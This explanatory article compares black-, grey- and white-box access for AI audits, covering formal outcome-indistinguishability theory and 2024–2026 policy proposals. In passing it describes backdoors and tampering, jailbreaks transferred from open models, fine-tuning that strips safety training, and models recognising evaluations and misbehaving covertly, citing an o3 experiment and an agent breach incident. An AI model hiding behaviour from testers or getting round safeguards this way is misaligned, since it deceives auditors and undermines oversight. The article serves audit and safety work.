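# Black-box and white-box AI audits: what each level of access can certify

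## Audits, access and tests: the basic concepts

An AI audit is a structured examination in which someone other than an AI system's builders checks a stated claim about the system. The claim may come from a law, as when a city wants evidence on whether a hiring tool favours one sex, or from the builder, as when a company promises that its image classifier stays accurate on noisy pictures. What an auditor can find out depends a good deal on what the company provides: a file of past outputs, permission to run the system on new inputs, or the system itself, including all the numbers set by training. Companies, regulators and researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Theoretical computer scientists have studied the related, more precise question of how hard it is to fool a test that has limited computing power and a given level of access to the model.

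Authors disagree about whether a company can audit itself. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, count a company's examination of itself as an audit, along with examinations by external auditors it hires and by regulators or journalists it does not hire. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the word only for examinations by outsiders. They also distinguish two activities that an audit may include. Verification determines whether a specific claim, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, is true. Evaluation measures or describes a system and need not start from a claim.

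Checking a claim means deciding beforehand what would count against it. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that must keep a required accuracy under a specified kind of image noise. The auditor adds that noise to test images and counts the errors. Ten thousand images would be enough to estimate the accuracy to within about one percentage point, with a small, calculable chance of being wrong, provided the test images resemble those the classifier will meet in use. Certifying a claim means establishing it in this way, with a stated margin of error, a stated chance of being wrong and stated assumptions. This test would certify accuracy only under the specified noise, not under other conditions such as fog.

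### Kinds of access

Policy writers took their vocabulary from software testing. The definitions below come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which argues one side of the dispute, as its title shows.

- *Black-box access*: the auditor designs inputs, runs the system on them and studies the outputs.
- *Grey-box access*: the auditor also gets some limited internal information, such as the values of certain inner neurons or the probabilities from which a language model draws its next word.
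- *White-box access*: the auditor gets the full system. That includes the weights (the numbers that training has set), the activations (intermediate values on the way to an output), the gradients (how a result would shift if one nudged each number) and the ability to train the model further.
- *Outside-the-box access*: the auditor gets information about how the company built and uses the system, such as training data, documentation, methods and the results of internal tests.

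Casper and colleagues add a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which auditors may run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and say that access to the weights is like being able to inspect every component as well.

Papers use these terms differently. Cen and Alur include the training procedure and the source code in "white-box" access, but usually not the training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, includes the training data too. It also gives "grey-box" a different meaning: access to the logs, prompts and tool-call records that a firm holds when it runs a model it did not build. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, replace the colour terms with a series of access levels that starts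 with the model's output, then adds the raw scores behind the output, and then the hidden layers one at a time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, keep the colour terms for access to the model and treat information about the model and the time allowed for testing as two further dimensions.

European law lists the kinds of access instead of using a label such as "white-box". Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a request for access to a general-purpose model may cover programming interfaces, internal access, source code, weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the means to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction. The list is clumsier than the label, but a reader knows what access the evaluator had.

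The terms "black-box" and "white-box" also blur a distinction the theory depends on, between reading existing records and running the model on new inputs. An investigator who arrives after an incident may have only recorded inputs and outputs. *AI Forensics* calls this "black-box" access, although Casper and colleagues reserve the term for auditors who choose their own inputs. New York City's rules on bias audits of hiring tools do make the distinction. According to Cen and Alur, the rules require "historical data" from the tool's actual use and permit "test data", such as synthetic applicants, only when the historical data are too limited for a statistically significant result. Producing test data requires at least the ability to query the tool. The theory has clearer terms for the two kinds of access: *sample access* means the auditor sees only past cases, their outcomes and the model's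 predictions on them, while *query access* means the auditor can run the model on inputs of its choice.

### The medical board and its test

Both names come from a formal framework for predictors in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020). A predictor is a model that gives each individual a probability for a yes-or-no outcome, such as surviving five years after a cancer diagnosis or repaying a loan. These probabilities are hard to check because we see each individual's outcome only once, as a yes or a no, and never see the probability itself.

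Dwork and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the predictor as a simulator. If it gives a patient a 0.7 chance of survival, the simulator records that patient as "survived" with 70 per cent probability. Doing this for every patient produces an invented history, which should look like the real one if the predictor is good.

Their illustration is a medical board that audits a program for estimating five-year survival under a given treatment. The board receives patient files. The outcome in the files is either what really happened or the result of the coin toss, and the board tries to tell which. It plays the part of a *distinguisher*: a test of bounded computing power that receives an object from one of two sources and answers 0 or 1. The distinguisher's *advantage* is the difference between how often it answers 1 on one source and how often it does so on the other. Write $i$ for a patient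 drawn at random, $o^*_i$ for the real outcome, $\tilde{o}_i$ for the simulated one and $A$ for the distinguisher. Then

$$\text{advantage}(A) = \left|\Pr[A(i, o^*_i) = 1] - \Pr[A(i, \tilde{o}_i) = 1]\right|.$$

A predictor has *outcome indistinguishability* for a given class of distinguishers if none of them has an advantage above some small number $\varepsilon$.

Suppose 30 per cent of patients are over seventy and 40 per cent of them survive, but the program gives every patient over seventy a 0.6 probability of survival. The distinguisher answers 1 exactly when a file shows a survivor over seventy. It then answers 1 on 12 per cent of real files and 18 per cent of simulated ones, an advantage of 0.06. A few hundred files would be enough to detect this difference.

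The board may see more or less of the program itself, and this gives four levels.

1. *No access to predictions*. The board sees the patient's file and an outcome.
2. *Sample access*. The board also sees the program's prediction for that patient.
3. *Query access*, which the theory calls oracle access. The board may also run the program on other patients, including imaginary ones: the same woman with a smaller tumour, for instance.
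4. *Code access*. The board holds the full description of the program.

Seeing the predictions can reveal an error that can't be detected from the outcomes alone. Suppose the program predicts a 0.9 chance of survival for half the patients and 0.3 for the other half, by a rule too intricate for the board to work out from the files, while the true survival rate is 0.6 in both halves. Without the predictions, the board sees 60 per cent survivors in both the real and the simulated files. With them, it can count the patients who scored 0.9 and survived. They make up 30 per cent of the real files and 45 per cent of the simulated ones, so the advantage rises from 0 to 0.15.

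Each level of access includes the ones below it, since a board with the code can run the program. But running a program takes computing power, and a distinguisher too small to execute the code cannot make full use of it. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the distinguishers at the code-access level grow with the length of the program's description.

Outcome indistinguishability compares how often a distinguisher answers 1 on real outcomes and on outcomes generated from the predictor, and neither answer counts as a pass or a fail. Suppose a distinguisher compares survival rates in two groups of patients. If the groups fare differently in reality, it will detect a predictor that treats them alike but not one that reproduces the gap. A bias audit of the New York kind compares selection rates between groups, and would count a large gap against the tool even if the gap matched reality exactly.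 Outcome indistinguishability therefore cannot replace that sort of audit.

A predictor can also pass an audit's tests without being accurate. Dwork and colleagues suppose that half of all individuals are certain to have a positive outcome and half are certain not to, but that no efficient computation can tell the two groups apart. A predictor that answers 0.5 for everybody then passes every efficient test, although it is off by 0.5 in every case. With no limit on computing power and a distinguisher for every possible subset of patients, only predictors close to the truth would pass, but nobody could run that audit. A board can therefore certify a predictor only relative to the class of tests it is able to carry out.

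### From policy terms to formal levels

The two vocabularies line up roughly as follows.

| Policy term | Nearest formal level | What the medical board would hold |
|---|---|---|
| No common term | No access to predictions | Files and outcomes |
| Past records ("historical data" in New York) | Sample access | Files, outcomes and the program's prediction for each file |
| Black-box | Query access | The same, plus the right to run the program on any patient it can describe |
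| Grey-box | None; between query and code access | Some intermediate values from the program's calculation |
| White-box | Code access | The whole program, weights included |
| Outside-the-box | None | Training data, design documents, the builder's own test results |

The word "context" is ambiguous here. An offer of "outputs with context" could mean each output together with the case it belongs to, which is close to sample access. It could also mean documents about how the company developed the system, since Casper and colleagues use "contextual information" to describe outside-the-box access. The formal hierarchy does not cover such documents, because a distinguisher receives a case, an outcome and some view of the predictor, but no training set or internal test report. The documents are no less useful to an auditor for that, but the theorems cannot measure their value. Charnock and colleagues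 treat model information as a separate dimension, which fits these documents better than making them the highest level of the hierarchy would.

The term "code" can also be misleading. In the theory, it means the program that computes the predictions, which for a neural network is its architecture and weights. But Casper and colleagues list source code as outside-the-box information, separately from the weights.

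The translation fits language models even less well. A query to a predictor returns a probability, whereas a query to a language model through an ordinary interface returns a text sampled from a distribution, and the probabilities behind that text count as grey-box information. An auditor with black-box access to a chatbot therefore has somewhat less than the formal query level assumes. More seriously, a language model is not a probability predictor in the framework's sense, because it produces text, and for most text no later event corresponds to the patient's survival.

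The definitions have a version for text. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, define a distinguisher that takes a document up to some point and the next *k* tokens (words or pieces of words), and tries to tell whether those tokens came from the model or the training document. They prove that training a recurrent neural network of suitable size to predict the next token well enough makes the two indistinguishable to every distinguisher below a chosen size. But the comparison is with the training text, so a model that reproduced the errors in its training documents would pass. The distinguishers also receive only text and have no access to the model, which puts them at the lowest of the four levels.

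### Three questions that an auditor's test may decide

A test that separates two sources can serve different purposes, depending on the sources. The medical board wants to know whether the model matches reality. Other auditors want to know whether a model differs from an honest reference model, or whether the model users reach is the one the provider declared.

Auditors compare a model with an honest reference when somebody may have tampered with the model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game in which an attacker alters a function so that it misbehaves on a secret input, and a defender tries to notice when that input arrives. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers models that behave exactly like a safe one except on inputs that are rare in testing and common in use. Srivastava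 writes that the paper's passive, adaptive and white-box evaluators correspond to the sample, oracle and code levels of Dwork and colleagues. The types of access match only partly, because Srivastava's white-box evaluator may also use data from deployment, which code access does not include. The comparisons also differ, because Srivastava's evaluators try to tell an unsafe model from a safe one, whereas the medical board compares simulated outcomes with real ones.

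Customers who pay for a named language model may not always get it, since a provider can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats detecting this as a standard statistical problem. The auditor collects texts from the provider and from a reference copy of the model, then tests whether both sets come from the same distribution. The substitute may be very similar to the declared model, as in one case in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), where a provider swaps a model for a copy with its weights rounded to four bits.

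A test that compares a service with a single reference configuration can wrongly flag an honest provider, because providers serve the same model with different sampling settings, repetition penalties and hidden default instructions. These choices are usually undocumented, and each changes the distribution of the text. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) therefore tests against a set of legitimate configurations. On 26 honest services, its method raised a false alarm in at most 6.9 per cent of simulated audits. When a cheaper or older model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method detected the main substitutes in 33 to 100 per cent of audits, depending on the model and the type of request. Adapted versions of the two earlier tests, using the same set of configurations, detected none in the short-response trials. However, in one setting that imitates ordinary use, the new method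 never detected the previous release of the same model when that release came from the developer's own platform. *CertClaim* (2026) raises the same objection to methods that identify a model by its "fingerprint". If each model has only one reference configuration, an authorised variant can match some other model more closely than its own, while an unauthorised derivative most closely matches the model it imitates.

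An auditor who uses *API-TAIL* needs the weights of the declared model to score the texts that the service returns. The audit therefore combines query access to the service with code access to the declared model, and a single access level would describe it badly.

Some audits fall outside all three questions. For example, one task in the experiments of Goyal and colleagues is to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. This gap is a property of the classifier alone, so measuring it doesn't require comparing the classifier with reality or a reference model.

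Outcome indistinguishability concerns only how well a model matches reality, so a model can pass this test even if someone has tampered with it. If a survival predictor is exactly right about every patient and someone alters it for one patient in a million, real and simulated outcomes differ for that patient at most. No distinguisher can then reach an advantage above one in a million, even with access to the code. An auditor looking for tampering should still reject the altered program, and could detect the change by comparing it with an honest copy, if one exists. Inaccurate predictions also don't prove substitution, since a provider may serve exactly the model it declared and that model may predict badly. Applying a theorem about outcome indistinguishability to tampering or substitution requires specifying what replaces the real outcomes and proving the result again for that comparison.

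## The policy dispute over how much access auditors need

Arguments about auditors' access mix three kinds of claim. Some are about whether any auditor could establish a given fact from a given kind of access. Others are about resources, since an audit that is possible with queries alone may take far more time or computing power than the same audit with the weights. The third kind is about trust, including whether the company will show the auditor the real system and whether the auditor will keep the company's secrets. Theorems can settle only the first kind. Claims about resources require measurement, and trust depends on contracts, inspections and past conduct. The line between the first two kinds is a little blurred, because theorists treat a task as impossible if it needs more computation than anyone could ever carry out. Needing ten times as many queries only makes an attack more demanding,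 but no one could carry out an attack that needs $2^{100}$ queries.

### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues first argue that an auditor can't try every prompt a language model accepts, so they have to guess which ones matter and may miss failures that occur only on unusual inputs. Ordinary test sets have missed jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on a different behaviour). Casper and colleagues conclude that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions.

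This argument is about what an auditor can know, which depends on what the auditor assumes. An auditor who assumes that test images resemble those in use can certify a classifier's average accuracy, but not that it never fails, since one untested image could be the exception. The argument is therefore strong against audits that try to rule out rare failures, but weak against audits that measure rates.

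An auditor who queries a chatbot may also be testing filters that the company has placed before and after the model. If the chatbot won't explain how to make a poison, the auditor can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked its answer. The difference matters if a thief could run the model without the filter. The company could address this without giving the auditor access to the weights, by switching off the filters and letting the auditor query the model alone.

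The argument that white-box access allows stronger attacks is mostly about efficiency. An auditor with the gradients can calculate how to change each pixel of an image to push a classifier toward an error. An auditor with only queries can estimate the same gradients by trying many slightly different images. Casper and colleagues accordingly describe many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones. They acknowledge that some black-box methods are competitive for language models, where the white-box advantage is smaller because a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount. White-box searches do find a different sort of prompt, strings of apparent gibberish that a person would be unlikely to try. But attackers have built such prompts on openly available models and used them successfully against GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights they did not have.

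White-box access also permits "latent space" attacks, in which the auditor alters the model's activations instead of its input. Some failures are easier to trigger this way, so a model that withstands these attacks gives stronger assurance than one that withstands only adversarial prompts. A failure is harder to interpret, since there may be no prompt that would produce the altered activations.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, can show what somebody else could make the model do. Developers train models to withhold dangerous knowledge, but researchers have almost entirely undone such training by fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples. Queries to the finished model won't reveal how easily that can happen. This is a claim about what an auditor can know, though it concerns a modified model. The auditor needs permission to change the model, which a company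 can grant without handing over the weights. OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an interface.

The last technical argument concerns interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to collect conversations and look for pandering. An auditor with access to its activations can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If no classifier can do this, the chatbot has no information about the user's politics on which to base pandering, which is better evidence than any number of harmless conversations. In practice, though, the auditor can only show that the classifiers they tried failed, the same limitation that the medical board faced with its distinguishers.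 A successful classifier would also prove little, because a model may encode a user's politics without using them in its answers.

The paper's most ambitious claim about what auditors could learn is that a full understanding of the computation would go further and could show that a certain failure does not exist. But according to the paper, researchers have managed such thorough analysis only for simple tasks, and extending it to large models is an open problem.

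The paper also argues that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. It adds that a superficial audit can do harm by giving the public unwarranted confidence, and that if companies grant only black-box access now, regulators may come to accept it as the standard.

The case for outside-the-box information is simpler because some claims are about the data or the company's conduct, which even full access to the model is not the right evidence for. Researchers who examined widely used training sets found images of child abuse that others had overlooked. Checking a claim about copyright may also require the training data.

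*AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with backdoors and with models secretly loyal to one party, similarly concludes that black-box testing alone is insufficient for national security because it is unlikely to uncover some kinds of tampering. It recommends combining white-box tests with audits of the training data. Although white-box access reduces the resources some audits need, the paper acknowledges that a comprehensive audit of a model with hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters would require a lot of compute.

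### The case for queries as the minimum

Cen and Alur compare four things a company could open to an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the "skeleton" of the model (its architecture without the weights) and the trained model itself. Each of the first three is compatible with many different finished models, which may differ in accuracy, fairness or anything else an auditor cares about. Only the trained model shows how this particular system behaves. Cen and Alur therefore conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access, which is the weakest form of access to the trained model.

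This claim about knowledge is convincing for audits of behaviour, but the other kinds of access still have uses. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed algorithm gave a "reaction" such as an angry face five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists later found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur suggest that an early audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify that weighting. Such an audit would have raised a good question about the feed, although it would not have measured what the feed did.

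Those who favour queries also argue that an audit based on inputs and outputs needs no redesign when the developer changes the architecture, so regulators can standardise it and repeat it cheaply. Such an audit requires less technical skill and exposes less of the company's intellectual property. It also lets the auditor test cases that have not yet arisen, which past records don't allow.

Cen and Alur are less convincing when they state that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. They contrast AI with human recruiters, who can misreport their preferences when an auditor is watching. But the guarantee holds only if the auditor tests the same system, with the same settings, that ordinary users get, and if the model does not behave differently under test. Cen and Alur list protection against manipulation among the problems they leave open.

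To decide when an auditor needs more than queries, they treat the audit as a hypothesis test. Let $f$ be the system and let $g(f)$ measure how far it exceeds a legal limit, so that it complies when $g(f) \le 0$. For a hiring tool, $g(f)$ could be the gap between two groups' selection rates minus the largest gap the law allows. The auditor may presume compliance and look for enough evidence to reject it:

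$$H_0: g(f) \le 0 \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: g(f) > 0.$$

If the law presumes that a company complies, the company gains by disclosing little, because the presumption holds when evidence is scarce. If the law instead presumes a violation, the company has to supply evidence that it complied. The choice of presumption changes a company's incentive to cooperate, whatever level of access the law prescribes.

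New York's rules on hiring tools call for a "statistically significant" audit but don't specify whether the auditor should presume compliance. A significance test can only reject a presumption, so if the auditor presumes compliance and the tool does comply, collecting more data will not normally produce a significant result. Cen and Alur doubt that this audit needs anything beyond queries and a suitable set of applicants, since it measures selection rates. They expect that checking privacy, or whether a model has "unlearned" certain data, may require more.

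Cen and Alur also concede that black-box audits cannot reveal a developer's intentions, which much of American law considers when assigning blame, or show whether the developer followed good practice. Both sides therefore accept that some audits need more than queries. Cen and Alur think that access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to each. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that a trustworthy audit needs the extra access, at least where the stakes are high. An auditor can side with Cen and Alur when measuring a selection rate, but has good reason to side with Casper and colleagues when trying to rule out a backdoor.

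### Secrecy, theft and privacy

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over a draft of its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be "better methods for verifying the performance of an AI system" than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues, who quote the remark, call it unsubstantiated. If "source code" means the program without the trained weights, Google has a point, for the reason Cen and Alur give. If it means the complete model, the claim is wrong about how much auditors can learn, because anyone who holds the model can also run every input/output test. Input/output testing could still be more efficient, since reading billions of numbers is a poor way to estimate an error rate.

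Companies object to deeper access mainly because they fear that auditors will expose trade secrets, let somebody steal the weights or reveal personal data. These objections are about trust rather than whether deeper access is informative. The fear is reasonable. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, notes that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

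But black-box access carries similar risks. Goyal and colleagues point out that people can use an ordinary interface to extract training data, infer characteristics of a model or train a competing model on its answers. Showing the probabilities behind those answers makes some of this easier, and Charnock and colleagues note that analysts can use them to work out details of a model's architecture. Refusing white-box access therefore doesn't eliminate the risk of leaks, though only stolen weights give a thief the entire model.

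Casper and colleagues suggest three kinds of safeguard. The company can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run their analyses through an interface, perhaps after developing them on a mock version of the model. It can have auditors work on its premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Or it can rely on confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules like those in financial auditing. They add that auditors may pose less risk than the company's own employees, whom competitors regularly recruit.

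The interface is hard to design because some intermediate results, such as the products of weights and activations, might allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure that lets a developer contest a particular request and have somebody rule on it. Secure computing hardware could help, and Brundage and colleagues report a trial involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that protected both sides' information. When they wrote, though, such trials had covered only small models not in commercial use.

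To protect personal data, a company could let auditors run controlled searches of a training set without giving them a copy. Charnock and colleagues include this option at their highest level of disclosure. They also address the complaint that supervising outsiders takes up skilled employees' time. Agreed standards would shorten negotiations, and a single liaison officer could handle the auditors' requests. Precedents from banking and nuclear inspection make all these replies plausible, but they don't yet show that the arrangements work for a leading AI model at full scale.

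Companies also have a less respectable motive for secrecy. An audit may reveal poor performance or careless risk management and so expose the company to embarrassment or a lawsuit, a risk that better security does not reduce. This helps explain why companies try to control the terms of an investigation even after a serious incident. According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers who investigated a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could not query the main model involved.

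*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that growing secrecy makes black-box techniques more attractive to auditors. Using them is sensible for an outsider who has no other access, but secrecy doesn't change what they can establish. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to reveal its model's internals might offer the auditor more data or computing power instead. This can work when the auditor lacks only the resources to run enough queries, but it fails when the missing access contains information that no feasible number of queries would supply.

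### The proposals of 2026

Four proposals from the first half of 2026 address what access auditors should get. They are not all independent, since Stephen Casper is an author of two of them and of the 2024 paper, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Miles Brundage works, collaborated on a third.

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access for testing dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. Each level includes the one before it.

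- *AL1*: black-box access, together with versions of the model from different stages of training, a version without training in harmlessness, the model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought") and the ability to switch safety filters on and off. The company discloses the model's standing instructions and lists its safety measures. The evaluator has at least 20 business days.
- *AL2*: grey-box access, including fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model samples its words, and the probabilities of those words. The company also describes its internal test methods in detail.
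- *AL3*: white-box access, including activations and gradients, with full internal test reports and a detailed account of the training data. The evaluator has more than 20 business days.

At AL1, an evaluator could offer basic assurance at most and would probably find only obvious weaknesses. AL2 would support more reliable estimates of what the model can do, and AL3 would probably support the most accurate ones. Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies to provide.

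Much of the gain from AL1 to AL2 comes from needing fewer queries. Suppose a model answers a question with a forbidden word once in ten thousand tries. An auditor who sees only answers needs tens of thousands of them to estimate that rate, whereas one who sees the probability of every possible next word can read it directly. Fine-tuning gives auditors a different kind of information, about what the model could become. Charnock and colleagues think that richer access can partly make up for a short evaluation, but they deny that one kind of access can generally replace another. For instance, even an evaluator who has the whole training set may find it very hard to detect a backdoor with queries. This limits the bargains that Goyal and colleagues propose.

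Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) bases its argument on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test and behave differently in it. Apollo, which tests models for deception before release, cites an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent of cases when the experimenters removed the model's reasoning about being tested. An ordinary interface does not allow users to edit a model's reasoning in this way.

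Apollo Research asks for at least the unedited chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools and the intermediate activations. This is AL2 and part of AL3 on Charnock's scale, and it doesn't require developers to hand over a copy of the weights. If a developer has found a way to suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test, outside evaluators should be able to use it too. More generally, outside evaluators should have whatever access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it.

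An evaluator with this access could claim that a model still behaved well once the known signs of test recognition were gone, though the claim wouldn't cover undiscovered signs. The underlying argument is about what tests can show, since a model that can always recognise a test can pass it however it behaves elsewhere. Whether activations would reveal such a model is an empirical question, and Apollo Research argues only that training suppresses them less easily than it suppresses words. The demand for parity with internal testers is about trust. Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends, which is a reason to examine its argument closely but doesn't refute it.

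RUSI's report examines the security risks of the same access. Google supported the project, which drew on three workshops and a set of consultations, involving 39 experts in total, some from AI companies. Hurel and colleagues tabulate seven kinds of access against seven kinds of risk, including model theft, tampering, stolen passwords and accounts left open after an audit. A further column covers the use of a model as a weapon. The ratings of high, medium and low are the experts' judgements, not measured frequencies.

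The experts rate no kind of access as safe. Querying has one of the lowest overall risk ratings, but they rate its risk of jailbreaks as high. They consider the ability to change a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, the most dangerous. Yet Casper, Charnock and Apollo all want evaluators to have this ability, and Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is unlikely to create significant security risks. The two assessments are easier to reconcile if the evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy in an isolated environment, one of the safeguards RUSI lists. Tampering with that copy would not affect the model customers use, although somebody could still steal or misuse the copy.

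Hurel and colleagues expressly decline to define "sufficient access". They adopt the AL1 to AL3 scale and recommend conditions for granting any level: only the permissions that the evaluation requires, credentials that expire automatically, monitoring, and agreed procedures for reporting breaches. If these conditions were met, an auditor could say that the audit was secure, but could say nothing more about the model. The proposal therefore answers the objections about trust but not the question of what auditors can know.

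Brundage and colleagues extend auditing from the model to the company. An auditor's accurate findings about a firm's main product can still mislead the public if the firm also runs internal research models with broader permissions, or changes the product's instructions and tools a week later. Even complete white-box access to one model can't establish a claim about another. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" therefore combine access to models with access to records, staff and hardware.

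| Level | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months of black-box queries, with some internal scores; limited documents and interviews | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2 | Months of grey-box access; sample logs, records of decisions, wider interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
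| AAL-3 | Years of white-box access to all models; training data, continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Nobody has used a wholly unknown method of evasion or broken well-studied cryptography |

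The last column shows that the higher levels mainly remove assumptions about honesty. An AAL-1 auditor and an AAL-3 auditor may run the same test on the same model, but only the AAL-3 auditor has good reason to believe that there isn't a more dangerous model on another server. The formal hierarchy of sample, query and code access has no such distinction, because it is built on the assumption that the auditor is examining the right program.

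Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost \$300,000 to \$600,000, an AAL-2 audit \$1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought only AAL-1 was immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if there was investment in common methods and in protecting secrets, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become feasible during 2027.

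They also say that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may, and an independent body should settle any dispute. This has much the same effect as Cen and Alur's presumption of a violation, since withholding records counts against the company in both cases.

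## What theory says about audits of past records

An auditor who has only past cases, their outcomes and the model's predictions can check whether the predictions match the outcomes on average, both within any group the auditor can identify and at each level of predicted risk. Dwork and colleagues proved that the two lower levels of their hierarchy (no access to predictions and sample access) amount to little more than such checks. They also proved that a model can pass every check up to a given size without being close to the truth, and that this model need not be very large.

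### From tests to averages

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the class of all the tests the auditor could run, and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance. Without access to predictions, outcome indistinguishability means that no distinguisher $A$ in $\mathcal{A}$ has an advantage above $\varepsilon$ when it sees only the individual $i$ and an outcome, either real ($o^*_i$) or simulated ($\tilde{o}_i$). With sample access, the distinguisher also receives the model's prediction $\tilde{p}_i$, and the condition for every $A$ in $\mathcal{A}$ becomes

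$$\left|\Pr[A(i, o^*_i, \tilde{p}_i) = 1] - \Pr[A(i, \tilde{o}_i, \tilde{p}_i) = 1]\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The prediction is the same in both terms, and only the outcome changes.

The condition without predictions is nearly the same as *multiaccuracy*, which requires the average prediction to match the average outcome in every group $S$ from a chosen collection, to within a tolerance $\alpha$:

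$$\left|\mathbb{E}[o^*_i - \tilde{p}_i \mid i \in S]\right| \le \alpha.$$

A group defines a test in which the distinguisher answers 1 when the individual belongs to the group and the outcome is positive. The test's advantage is the error in the group's average multiplied by the group's share of the population. In the earlier example, the program overstated survival among patients over seventy by 0.2, and they made up 30 per cent of patients, so the advantage was 0.06. A test, in turn, defines two groups: the individuals for whom it answers 1 when shown a positive outcome, and those for whom it answers 1 when shown a negative one. If the average prediction is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true rate in both groups, the test's advantage is at most $\varepsilon$. Deciding who belongs to a group takes about as much computation as running the matching test, so the tests an auditor has the computing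 power to run correspond to the groups the auditor can identify.

The match is only approximate because small groups hardly affect the advantage. An error of 0.2 in a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population gives an advantage of 0.002. An auditor who wants to protect small groups must therefore set $\varepsilon$ far below the error they will tolerate within a group.

Sample access corresponds in the same way to *multicalibration*. Among the members of each group who receive a given prediction $v$, the share with a positive outcome must be close to $v$:

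$$\left|\mathbb{E}[o^*_i \mid \tilde{p}_i = v,\ i \in S] - v\right| \le \alpha.$$

The definition exempts predictions that are very rare within a group, because checking them would take too many records. The exemptions cover at most a fraction $\alpha$ of any group.

### A worked example

Suppose a program gives half the population a 0.8 probability of a positive outcome and the other half 0.2, while everyone's true probability is 0.5. The average prediction, 0.5, is correct, but the errors appear when the auditor looks at each person's prediction and outcome together.

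| Prediction and outcome | Share of real records | Share of simulated records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, positive | 25% | 40% |
| 0.8, negative | 25% | 10% |
| 0.2, positive | 25% | 10% |
| 0.2, negative | 25% | 40% |

One test outputs 1 when the prediction is 0.8 and the outcome is positive. This happens on 25 per cent of real records and 40 per cent of simulated ones, so the test's advantage is the difference, 0.15. About 100 records would be enough to tell real from simulated with a 5 per cent chance of error either way. If the test also outputs 1 when the prediction is 0.2 and the outcome is negative, its advantage rises to 0.3, the highest possible here, and about 25 records would be enough.

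An auditor who can't see the predictions has to find a group in which the average prediction is wrong. If a fraction $q$ of a group received 0.8 and the rest received 0.2, the average prediction is $0.2 + 0.6q$, which differs from the true rate of 0.5 unless $q$ is one half. If the program gave 0.8 to exactly those over fifty, and they are half the population, the auditor can test that group and again gets an advantage of 0.15. If the best group the auditor can find is half the population, and 60 per cent of it received 0.8, the advantage falls to 0.03. If every group the auditor can identify is split evenly, the advantage is about zero.

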